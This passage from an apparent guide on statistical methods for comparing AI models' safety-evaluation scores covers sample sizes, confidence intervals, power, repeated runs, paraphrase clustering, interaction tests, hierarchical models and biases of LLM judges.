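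Narrow margins require many prompts. If two models are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing it takes about

N = (2.93 × SD of the differences / margin)²

prompts. With the SD of 0.90 from Models A and B, that is 28 prompts for a margin of half a point and about 111 for a quarter of a point. For binary scores, suppose one model is safe and the other unsafe on 10% of prompts, split evenly. A margin of five percentage points then takes about 340 prompts. Developers who only want to show that a new version is not much less safe than the old one need to check one end of the interval, which reduces this to about 250.

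### What no failures can rule out

A model with no unsafe answers on a short test may still have a high unsafe rate. If its true rate is p, the chance that it answers all n prompts safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Prompts, all answered safely | 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
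| 20 | 14% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For 30 prompts or more, 3/n is a good shortcut. In the invented dataset, neither A nor B scored below 3 on any of the twelve prompts, but each could still score 1 or 2 on as many as 22% of similar prompts. Within a single theme, a model with no score below 3 on four prompts could still score 1 or 2 on as many as 53% of similar prompts, so four prompts are too few to show that it is usually safe.

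Standard benchmarks have more prompts, but still too few to rule out rare harms. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* is a catalogue entry for a benchmark of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. It marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the benchmark no longer separates the leading models well. A perfect result on it is consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 3%, or 30,000 answers in every million. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* lists 450 prompts, which lowers the limit to 0.7%. That benchmark mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so its limit covers wrongful refusals and unsafe answers together.

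Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible harm rates, one half the other. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all 520 favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. For 0.05% over 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. Clean results are less informative for rarer harms because even the worse model would probably pass. After auditing eight test suites, Kaur judged them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

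Using an attack that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can also help. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such attack fails, the odds that the model is safe increase by a factof nine. If unsafe models responded unsafely to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and safe models to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 of those prompts, all answered safely, to shift the odds as much. The attack's figures are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

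### Intervals that are too narrow

The most common confidence interval for a percentage is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages over many independent observations roughly follow a normal curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval on binary scores by simulating 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and counting how often it contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Intervals from resampling the data were also too narrow.

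The standard interval fails when a model gives only safe answers. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and appears to establish a 100% safe rate. When the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%, the interval can also include impossible values. If scores of 4 and 5 count as safe, Model A gave 11 safe answers out of 12, and the standard interval runs from 76% to 107%.

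Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, each of which takes one line of code. The Wilson interval solves for the true rates that are compatible with the observed rate, instead of estimating the standard error from the data. It runs from 65% to 99% for Model A, and from 76% to 100% for a model with 12 safe answers out of 12. The Bayesian interval treats all true rates as equally likely before seeing the data. With s safe answers out of n, it is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, which runs from 75% to 99.8% for 12 out of 12.

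The choice of interval is less settled for the difference between two models' scores on the same prompts. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of scores. Arawjo tested that method against the Bonett-Price interval and found that Bonett-Price had better coverage in the worst cases, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that resampling gives intervals that are too narrow for small sets of binary scores.

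### Estimating power before collecting data

Evaluators can estimate how many prompts they need before they pay for any ratings. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for two models on shared prompts:

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD of the differences / difference to detect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With an SD of 0.90, detecting a difference of half a point requires 26 prompts, and a quarter of a point requires 102. Solved for the difference, the formula shows that the smallest difference twelve prompts can reliably detect is 0.73 points. For four prompts it gives 1.26 points, but the signed-rank test can't detect a difference of any size with four prompts. The formula uses the normal curve, so it is unreliable for samples this small.

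For binary scores, the SD follows from the two unsafe rates and the correlation between the models. If the correlation is 0.3, distinguishing unsafe rates of 15% and 5%, the extremes in the hand, foot and mouth study, would take about 100 prompts, five times as many as the researchers used. At the same correlation, distinguishing 10% from 5% would take about 310 prompts, and 1% from 0.5% about 3,350.

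Online calculators can mislead here, because many are designed for models tested on separate prompts. Multiplying a calculator's answer for each group by one minus the correlation, a shortcut Kotawala describes, can give too small a number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the correct number of questions is 1,028, but the shortcut gives 515 with three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala compared.

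The difference in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter, chosen in advance. Some researchers instead use the difference they observed and report the resulting "power" to explain a non-significant result. This adds no information beyond the p-value, since a result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%. In Kotawala's example, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, with p = 0.049. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

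A simulation can handle ties, coarse scales and corrections that the formula ignores:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Specify how often each pair of scores occurs if that difference exists, using an earlier evaluation or a pilot as a guide.
3. Draw as many prompts as the planned study would have.
4. Run the planned test on them, with its treatment of ties and its correction.
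5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Change the number of prompts until the power is acceptable, which by custom means 80%.

Evaluators who already have scores on a larger benchmark can draw prompts from the ones already scored. Kotawala did this for three pairs of models, drawing as many questions as the formula recommended, and the power was within about three percentage points of the intended 80%.

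If one model scores a point higher than another on 50% of prompts, a point lower on 20%, and the same on the other 30%, it has a small but real average lead of 0.3 points. Because all the nonzero differences are the same size, the power of the exact signed-rank test can be calculated directly, without simulation.

| Prompts | Power | Average lead in the significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | – |
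| 12 | 14% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 27% | 0.51 |
| 65 | about 80% | 0.33 |
| 100 | about 95% | 0.31 |

The formula gives 54 prompts for this case, which is somewhat too few because the exact test is conservative when the differences are this coarse. Correcting for three models raises the requirement from about 65 prompts to 85. Evaluators need 85 prompts per theme to have the same power within each theme.

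Arawjo set the minimum in evalstats at 15 items partly because false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power. He says the cutoff is only loosely based on his simulations. A study that meets it may still be able to detect little, as the 27% for 20 prompts in the table shows.

Arawjo demonstrates the same point with real data. He wrote eight versions of the instructions for a small language model that sorts customer support messages into categories, and scored each version on 120 messages. He repeatedly drew 20 of those messages and checked what an analyst would have concluded from them alone. Picking the version with the highest score was wrong 43% of the time. The corrected comparisons avoided such mistakes but ruled out the worst version in only 3% of the draws. With 80 messages, they ruled it out in 97% of the draws, along with about two of the other seven versions,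 and never ruled out the best one.

The jump from 3% to 97% may be larger than it would be in a new study. Eighty messages are two-thirds of the full set, so if Arawjo drew them without repeats, each 80-message draw closely resembled the full set, which defined the right answer. The demonstration also involved 28 comparisons, and with fewer, the 20-message draws would have been more likely to produce that answer.

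### Why significant results from small samples overstate the difference

The last column of the table shows that small samples also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. The true lead is 0.3 points in every row, but the significant results with twelve prompts have an average lead of 0.64. With twelve prompts, significance here requires at least six more wins than losses, which means a lead of at least 0.5. Only samples that overstate the true lead by luck can reach that threshold, so anyone who reads only the significant results sees, on average, a difference more than twice as large as the real one.

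With 100 prompts, nearly every sample is significant, so keeping only the significant ones excludes few samples and their average is close to the truth. The exaggeration comes from low power and would occur with any test, including one whose false-positive rate is exactly 5%.

This can also make the follow-up study too small. If the evaluators plan a repeat by assuming that the true lead is 0.64, the formula gives twelve prompts with the true SD of 0.78, the same number as before. The repeat then has a 14% chance of a significant result, and a nonsignificant result would look like evidence that the first finding was false. The evaluators can avoid this by planning for the smallest difference that matters.

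Picking the theme with the largest gap has the same effect, even without a significance test. Suppose two models differ by the same amount in all three themes, each theme has four prompts, and the per-prompt differences have an SD of 0.90. The largest of the three observed gaps will exceed the true one by about 0.4 points on average. To estimate the true gap in that theme, evaluators should measure it again on new prompts.

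## Generalising from the tested prompts to the theme

"Model A is safer than Model C on self-harm" can mean that A gave safer answers to the four self-harm prompts in the invented dataset. It can also mean that A would give safer answers to self-harm messages in general, which those four prompts represent. Most readers want the second claim, which needs far more evidence.

In a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. The same distinction applies to safety scores.

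A claim about the tested prompts alone is uncertain only because a model may answer the same prompt differently next time. If A and C always repeated their answers exactly, A's lead of 1.75 points on self-harm would be certain for the four prompts but still very uncertain for the whole theme. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Either total could easily change by five with another 100 questions, so the second model isn't reliably better.

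Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual standard error gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy.

Sometimes a claim about the tested prompts alone is enough, as when a developer wants to know whether 50 known attacks still work on a new version. But an evaluator who writes "safer on self-harm" is making a claim about the whole theme.

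### Hand-picked prompts

Generalising from the tested prompts to the theme usually relies on the assumption that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states openly. Few safety datasets are built this way. Evaluators write prompts themselves, choose clear examples of each risk, and drop any that seem odd. The standard error then describes, at best, how much the result would vary if the same people wrote another set in the same way. It doesn't measure the difference between their prompts and what users type.

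Selecting prompts for their difficulty also makes the results harder to generalise. The requests in the *Scam2Prompt* study had already led earlier models to produce malicious code, so the failure rates on them are a poor guide to those on ordinary coding requests. Selection can distort comparisons between models too. If evaluators keep only the prompts on which Model C once failed, the set targets C's weaknesses but not A's.

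A small p-value from a Friedman or signed-rank test is sound evidence that the models behave differently on the tested prompts, however the evaluators chose them. Extending that result to the theme requires a separate argument that the prompts represent it, because the p-value doesn't measure how representative they are.

Evaluators can better support generalising to the theme by defining it first, collecting a large pool of prompts from real use, and drawing the test prompts from that pool at random. Sampling from an existing benchmark helps less, because the result generalises only to that benchmark. A check that takes less work is to have a second team write its own prompts from the same definition and see whether the gaps between the models are similar.

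### Repeated runs are not extra prompts

Running each prompt several times reduces the noise from a model's own randomness, but not the noise from the choice of prompts. For the average difference between two models on n prompts, each run K times,

variance = s²(prompt)/n + s²(run)/(nK).

Here s²(prompt) measures how much the true gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and s²(run) measures how much a single observed difference varies around its prompt's true gap. With both set to 0.5, the standard errors are as follows.

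| Design | Answers per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 prompts, run once | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 prompts, run ten times | 40 | 0.37 |
| 20 prompts, run twice | 40 | 0.19 |
| 40 prompts, run once | 40 | 0.16 |

With four prompts, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.5/4) = 0.35, however many runs are made. For a fixed number of answers, more prompts are always at least as good as more runs, because the first term shrinks as n grows and the second depends only on the total nK.

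Repeated runs make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one more run, the most efficient number of runs is about

K = √(c × s²(run)/s²(prompt)).

If scores vary as much between prompts as between runs of the same prompt, and writing and checking a prompt costs 25 times as much as generating and scoring a run, the most efficient number of runs per prompt is five.

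The relative size of run noise and question noise differs between evaluations. Wang compared many pairs of models on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, and found that run noise was typically larger than question noise once the models were matched by question. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a paired comparison needed a gap of about 8 percentage points for significance with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 after averaging many answers. Wang measured only correctness, so the balance could be different for safety scores. On a creative task, inventing uses for plastic bottles, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% to 34% of the variance to differences between runs of the same model and prompt.

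Two sets of prompts with the same average score can need different kinds of further testing. The NIST summary describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, the pattern was reversed. An evaluator would gain more from adding new questions to the first task and from repeating runs on the second.

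Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to reduce variation between runs. Doing so can turn that variation into variation between questions, which averaging over runs can't remove. In his example, a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question scores either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The temperature should match the one users will get. Averaging over runs doesn't remove the effect of that choice either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting such fixed choices as a sensitivity check, along with the main estimate.

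### Collapsing the runs before a test

Before running a Friedman or signed-rank test, evaluators should combine each model's scores from repeated runs of a prompt into a single number, normally their average. The test then still has one row per prompt. Averages also produce fewer ties than single scores.

Entering every run as a separate row makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. With four prompts run ten times each and the variances above, the calculated standard error would be about 0.15 instead of the true 0.37. A test at the 5% level would then give a significant result about 40% of the time, even if the two models were equally safe on the theme.

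Averaging can hide rare failures, and a majority vote hides them more thoroughly. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to one prompt 10% of the time. In three runs, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 27%, but the chance that most of the answers are unsafe is under 3%. If a thousand users sent that prompt, about 100 would still receive an unsafe answer. The evaluators should keep the number of unsafe runs for each prompt next to the average. They could also report the worst score, but only if every model has the same number of runs, since more runs give a model more chances to fail.

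Broadwater (2026, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*) ran four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024. (Another account of the study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gives about 225 prompts.) Each model answered every prompt at temperature zero, three times in a conventional test and 100 times in a deeper one. The models' average safety scores in the conventional test ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. Every model had fewer prompts with no failures in the deeper test than in the conventional test.

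That drop was almost inevitable, because a model has many more chances to fail in 100 runs than in three. It doesn't show that three runs underestimate a model's failure rate, since the average rate over three runs is an unbiased estimate of it. Broadwater also reports that the comparison between models changed. Part of that change may come from the scoring, because the conventional test used a three-level scale while the deeper one only recorded whether each answer was a failure.

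The gap between the models depended heavily on the definition of failure. Google's Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%. Also counting answers that should have been refusals as failures raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma at 19.5% but raised GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Gemma therefore failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, and more runs would not show which definition is right.

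Each model's 9,000 answers came from only 90 prompts. If the answers are treated as independent, Gemma's harmful rate of 5.4% has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. If all answers to the same prompt received the same verdict, the standard error would be 2.4 points, ten times larger. Within one risk category, each model has 500 answers but only five prompts, too few for a two-sided signed-rank test to reach p < 0.05.

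The number of runs needed depends on their purpose. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three runs per prompt. Broadwater found that estimated failure rates stabilised after about 20 to 50 runs. Three runs may be enough to establish how a model usually responds, but they reveal little about rare failures. Three safe answers are consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 63% on that prompt.

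### Near-paraphrases

Prompts that resemble one another also carry less information than their number suggests. For groups of m prompts, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r,

where r is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would provide the same precision. Twelve prompts in three groups of four, with r = 0.5, have a design effect of 2.5 and carry the information of 12/2.5 = 4.8 prompts. With r = 1 they would be worth three prompts, and with r = 0 all twelve.

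The same formula covers repeated runs, which are a group of identical prompts. With equal prompt and run variances, r is 0.5, so ten runs have a design effect of 5.5. Forty answers from four prompts therefore carry about as much information as seven answers from separate prompts, which gives the standard error of 0.37 found above.

Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks by comparing ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large. On MGSM, which has 2,500 mathematics questions made by translating 250 originals, it was 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 questions therefore give about the same precision as 700 independent ones.

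Those figures are for one model's average score. When comparing two models, r has to be the correlation between the *differences* in their scores. If a group of paraphrases is equally hard for both models, the difficulty cancels out. The problem arises when one wording exposes a weakness that only one model has, because its paraphrases will probably expose it too.

Such groups break the assumption, shared by the Friedman and signed-rank tests, that prompts are independent. Suppose two equally safe models answer three groups of four paraphrases, and all four differences in a group are always the same. The twelve signs then depend on only three coin tosses, which all agree a quarter of the time. When they agree, one model wins on all twelve prompts and the signed-rank test gives p = 2/4,096 = 0.0005, so its false-positive rate would be at least 25%.

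Averaging scores before the test works for translations and templates with one word changed, as well as for paraphrases. Evaluators should identify these groups from how they wrote the prompts, because a dozen prompts are too few to estimate r reliably. Prompts that share only a theme don't need averaging if the claim is limited to the themes tested. If the claim is about risks in general, each theme becomes one block.

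Averaging can leave very few blocks. With three groups, the signed-rank p-value can't fall below 0.25. Clustered standard errors keep all the prompts in the analysis, but they are unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered intervals were still too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave intervals that covered the true value as often as they should at every sample size simulated.

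### Significant in one theme but not in another

Suppose Model A leads Model B by 0.6 points on self-harm and 0.4 points on harassment, each with a standard error of 0.25. At the 5% level, the lead is significant on self-harm (p = 0.016) but not on harassment (p = 0.11). The data still provide almost no evidence that the lead depends on the theme, because the two leads differ by only 0.2 points, with a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.35 (p = 0.57).

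A model's lead is often significant in one theme but not in another, even when the true lead is the same in both. If each test has 50% power, exactly one of the two will be significant half the time. With 80% power, this still happens 32% of the time. The same lead is also more likely to be significant in a theme with more prompts or less varied scores.

Bhatnagar's comparison of prompt languages shows that statistical significance can be a poor guide to the size of a difference. In the six open models, Bhatnagar found a significant difference between Bengali and Hindi (corrected p = 0.040) but none between Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English (p = 1.000). The average bias scores, where higher is worse, were 1.46 for Bengali, 1.41 for Hindi and 1.30 for Hinglish, so the gap between Bengali and Hinglish was about three times the gap between Bengali and Hindi. Bhatnagar replaced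 negative scores with zero when averaging, which may explain part of the mismatch. Bhatnagar describes the non-significant pairs as a "uniform under-alignment plateau", but p-values of 1.000 don't establish that the languages are equal.

We need a separate test for an interaction between model and theme to tell whether the gap between two models changes from theme to theme. The Friedman test can't test for this because it has no term for the theme.

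### Contrasts of paired differences

The simplest method subtracts one model's score from the other's on every prompt, averages these differences within each theme, and compares the averages. The differences between A and C are 2, 1, 2 and 2 on self-harm and 0, 3, 1 and 1 on medical dosing. The contrast is the gap between their averages:

1.75 − 1.25 = 0.50.

The two themes contain different prompts, so this comparison needs a test for independent samples, even though the models' scores on each prompt are related. An exact Mann-Whitney test gives p = 32/70 = 0.46. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a 95% interval from −1.4 to 2.4 points. A's lead could be much larger on self-harm than on medical dosing, or the reverse.

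With three or more themes, a Kruskal-Wallis test or a one-way ANOVA can compare all the sets of differences at once. For A and C, the ANOVA gives F = 0.16 with 2 and 9 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.86. The three leads are closer together than chance alone would usually make them.

Unlike the rank tests in each theme, this method estimates how much the gap changes in points, but it needs many more prompts. For two themes of equal size, detecting a half-point change in the gap takes four times as many prompts as detecting a half-point gap overall. With the SD of 0.90 from Models A and B, that means 102 prompts (51 per theme) instead of 26. A change half as large as the overall gap, which is often more realistic, takes 16 times as many prompts to detect as the gap itself.

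A few prompts are occasionally enough to detect a very large interaction. With four prompts in each of two themes, the smallest possible Mann-Whitney p-value is 2/70 = 0.029, which requires every difference in one theme to exceed every difference in the other. Even this p-value is not significant after correcting for the three pairs of themes.

Interactions also depend on the scale. Suppose one model's unsafe rate is 20% on one theme and 2% on another, and a second model's rates are 10% and 1%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one, but the first model is twice as likely to fail in both themes. A five-point scale can also shrink the gap on an easy theme, because both models score close to 5 and have little room to differ. A report that claims an interaction should state the scale and check whether a ceiling could have produced it.

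### The aligned rank transform

The aligned rank transform was designed to extend rank methods to interactions. University of Washington's *ARTool*, a program for the method, first removes every effect from the scores except the one of interest. It then ranks the adjusted scores and runs an ANOVA on the ranks. For the interaction between model and theme, the adjusted score is

score − model's average − theme's average + overall average.

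Model A's score of 5 on prompt 1 becomes 5 − 4.50 − 3.92 + 3.86 = 0.44. The analyst reads only the interaction from the resulting ANOVA and repeats the procedure for any other effect. The standard procedure can give wrong results for follow-up comparisons, so they need a modified version, which *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests* (2021) provides.

The makers of ARTool say that the Aligned Rank Transform has appropriate false-positive rates. Tsandilas and Casiez dispute this in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, citing evidence that the method can fail to control false positives, including on discrete data. Lüpsen (2016) had already warned about such data in *The Aligned Rank Transform and discrete Variables*, after comparing the method with the ordinary F-test and six other non-parametric methods.

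The invented dataset shows why a five-point scale is a problem. After adjustment, Model A's 5s become 0.44 on self-harm, 0.36 on medical dosing and 0.69 on harassment, so identical scores receive different ranks. The adjustment depends on averages that are uncertain, especially with four prompts per theme. More prompts don't necessarily help. If hundreds of answers score 5, a tiny error in an average can move a whole block of them past another block, and ranking turns that error into a large difference. Ranking the original scores without adjustment isn't safe either, because it can create false interactions when both the models and the themes differ.

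For safety scores with many ties, the aligned rank transform is therefore a poor default. A contrast of paired differences is easier to check.

### Ordinal mixed models

A mixed model combines fixed effects, such as the models and themes an evaluator wants to compare, with random effects, such as prompts that represent a larger population. An ordinal version works with the probability of each score instead of averaging the scores:

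logit P(score ≤ c) = κ(c) − [model + theme + model × theme + prompt].

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A five-point scale has four thresholds, κ(1) to κ(4), and their spacing comes from the data, so the steps on the scale don't have to be equal. The prompt term follows a normal distribution centred on zero and represents how easy or hard each prompt is for every model. To test the interaction, the analyst fits the equation with and without the model × theme term and compares how well the two versions explain the scores.

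One equation can then use all the scores, estimate the interaction and handle missing answers, provided that the reason an answer is missing isn't related to the score it would have had. With repeated runs, the equation needs another random term for each combination of model and prompt. Without that term, extra runs count as extra prompts.

Keller and colleagues used the counterpart for right-or-wrong answers. In their evaluation, it gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. It also estimates the difficulty of every question, which can help evaluators find faulty ones. In a safety evaluation, a prompt that is unexpectedly hard for every model would be worth checking for faults.

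The invented dataset is too small for this method. With three models and three themes, the method has to estimate 13 quantities from 36 scores: four thresholds, two terms for models, two for themes, four for interactions and one for the spread of the prompts. The lowest threshold depends on the single answer that scored 1. If a model scored 5 on every prompt in a theme, its estimate for that theme would have no upper limit.

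The equation also assumes that a safer model is better by the same amount at every threshold. A model that usually scores 5 but sometimes scores 1 breaks this assumption, and these are the models that safety evaluators most need to describe correctly. Before trusting the result, evaluators should compare the predicted number of answers at each score with the actual number.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

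When there are few prompts per theme, the theme with the largest gap is often the one with the luckiest prompts. A hierarchical model reduces this problem by pulling each theme's estimate towards the overall average, a process called partial pooling. In a simple case,

pooled gap = w × theme's gap + (1 − w) × overall gap,

w = σ²(theme) / (σ²(theme) + s²/n),

where σ(theme) is the SD of the true gaps between themes, s is the SD of the differences between prompts, and n is the number of prompts per theme. Suppose σ(theme) is 0.3 and s is 0.9. With four prompts, w is 0.31. Model A's leads over B of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 points then become 0.52, 0.37 and 0.37. With 40 prompts per theme, w would be 0.82, and the estimates would stay close to the observed leads.

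Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models to evaluation results. They warn that analysing each domain separately leads to overstated claims about where one model beats another. For a simple set of themes, their equations for right-or-wrong answers reduce to

correct answers ~ Binomial(n, p)

logit(p) = model + σ(theme) × z,

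where z follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, separately for each model and theme. The analyst also chooses priors, which state how plausible different values are before seeing the data. The result is a range of plausible values for every quantity, including the contrast between two themes, which rank tests can't provide.

This version has no term for a theme that is hard for every model, so it mixes general difficulty with the interaction. It also has no term for individual prompts, so it loses the benefit of matching the models on shared prompts. Evaluators can add both terms, and Luettgau and colleagues' own analysis of an agent benchmark includes terms for difficulty level and task.

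That benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks, and the models tried each one about ten times. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial distribution would produce more mixed results, so a beta-binomial one, which allows the success rate to vary between tasks, fitted the data better. When all ten runs agree, they provide little more information than a single run.

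Luettgau and colleagues claim that the approach remains reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but they don't test this against known answers in their examples. In their comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the smallest set had 257 questions, and the hierarchical model found much the same differences as ordinary t-tests. The GAIA data had few runs per task but 11,650 observations in total.

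With little data, the priors can determine the result. In that comparison, the prior for σ(theme) favours values of about 0.1 or less on the logit scale. At a safe rate of 80%, a difference of 0.1 is 1.6 percentage points. Data from hundreds of questions can outweigh this prior, but four prompts are too few, so the analysis would show little difference between themes almost regardless of the scores. Three themes are also too few to estimate σ(theme) well, however many prompts each one has. Evaluators should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report whether the conclusion changes.

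One of the paper's rules is unsafe for small samples. Under this rule, two models count as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies inside the wider one. If we assume beforehand that all true rates are equally likely, a model with three safe answers out of four has an interval from 28% to 95%, and a model with 80 out of 160 has one from 42% to 58%. The two would count as equivalent, although the first model's interval is wide only because it answered just four prompts.

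## When a language model gives the scores

A statistical test takes the scores as given, so any mistakes a judge model makes are counted as part of the tested models' behaviour. The result can then be wrong even if the analyst chose the right test and ran it correctly.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Take the true score to be the one that careful human raters would give. On any prompt,

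judge's difference = true difference + (error on model A − error on model B).

A judge that scores every answer half a point too high makes the same error on both models, so the error cancels. The bias can still slightly reduce statistical power by pushing more answers up to the maximum score, which creates ties.

Random errors in the judge's scores average out over many prompts, but they reduce the test's power. Suppose the true differences between two models' scores have an SD of 0.90, and the judge's errors on each answer are independent with an SD of 0.5. The SD of the judged differences rises to √(0.81 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.14, and detecting a gap of half a point takes 42 prompts instead of 26.

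An error that favours one model does not cancel or average out. Suppose models D and E deserve the same score on every prompt, but the judge gives E an extra point on every second prompt, which raises E's average score by half a point.

| Prompts | E's average lead | Signed-rank p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.0000001 |

The p-values are correct for the judge's scores, which do differ between the models. More prompts only give a more precise estimate of the judge's bias. If the score differences between two models have an SD of 0.90 across prompts, a half-point bias would produce a significant result about half the time with 12 prompts and 98% of the time with 50.

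### What judges favour

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judge models pairs of answers to safety prompts that were identical except that one began with an apology. The right verdict was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copy's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. Command R favored the copy without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral. In a more realistic test, adding an apology to all of one model's answers shifted its win rate by up to 15 points. Lengthening the answers without changing their meaning shifted it by less than 2.5 points. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current judges.

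Judges may also favour their own answers. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7 score five models' answers, including their own, to 270 questions about digital security and privacy. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest average, while Claude 4.7 gave it to GPT 5.5. GPT 5.5 may have been the best, but its ranking and Gemini's can't both be right. The researchers averaged the three judges' scores, so each of the three commercial models had one judge that might favour it, while the two open-weight models had none.

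To separate favouritism from quality, an evaluator has to compare several judges on the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters*, where judges from four families of open models chose between pairs of answers to 194 general prompts. No model judged its own answers. Yi's answers received 49.7% of the available support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. All four families received more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have made the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

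But the evidence on families is mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than other judges did. Evaluators therefore can't subtract a standard amount for family bias. They can choose a judge from a family outside the comparison, although that judge may still favour apologies.

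Using several judges helps less if they share faults, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. In Atil, Gupta and colleagues' *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), pairs of students and three large models rated the harmfulness of three small models' answers to 984 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' rankings had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 with one another but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students'. The judges also found fewer answers harmful than the students did.

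### False positives on raw judge scores

Arawjo's simulations of paired tests assumed that the scores were correct, but he also simulated biased judges. He generated human scores with no true difference between the groups, then added errors that researchers have documented in real judges, including a preference for one group, a preference for longer answers, a reluctance to use the ends of the scale, and random noise. The largest bias was 0.30 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on a five-point scale. He ran 2,046 scenarios for each test, with 200 datasets per scenario, and counted how often the test wrongly reported a difference at the 5% level.

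| Test | Raw judge scores | After correction | Worst scenario after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 15.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% |
| Signed-rank | 15.6% | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| Friedman | 17.2% | 5.1% | 12.0% |

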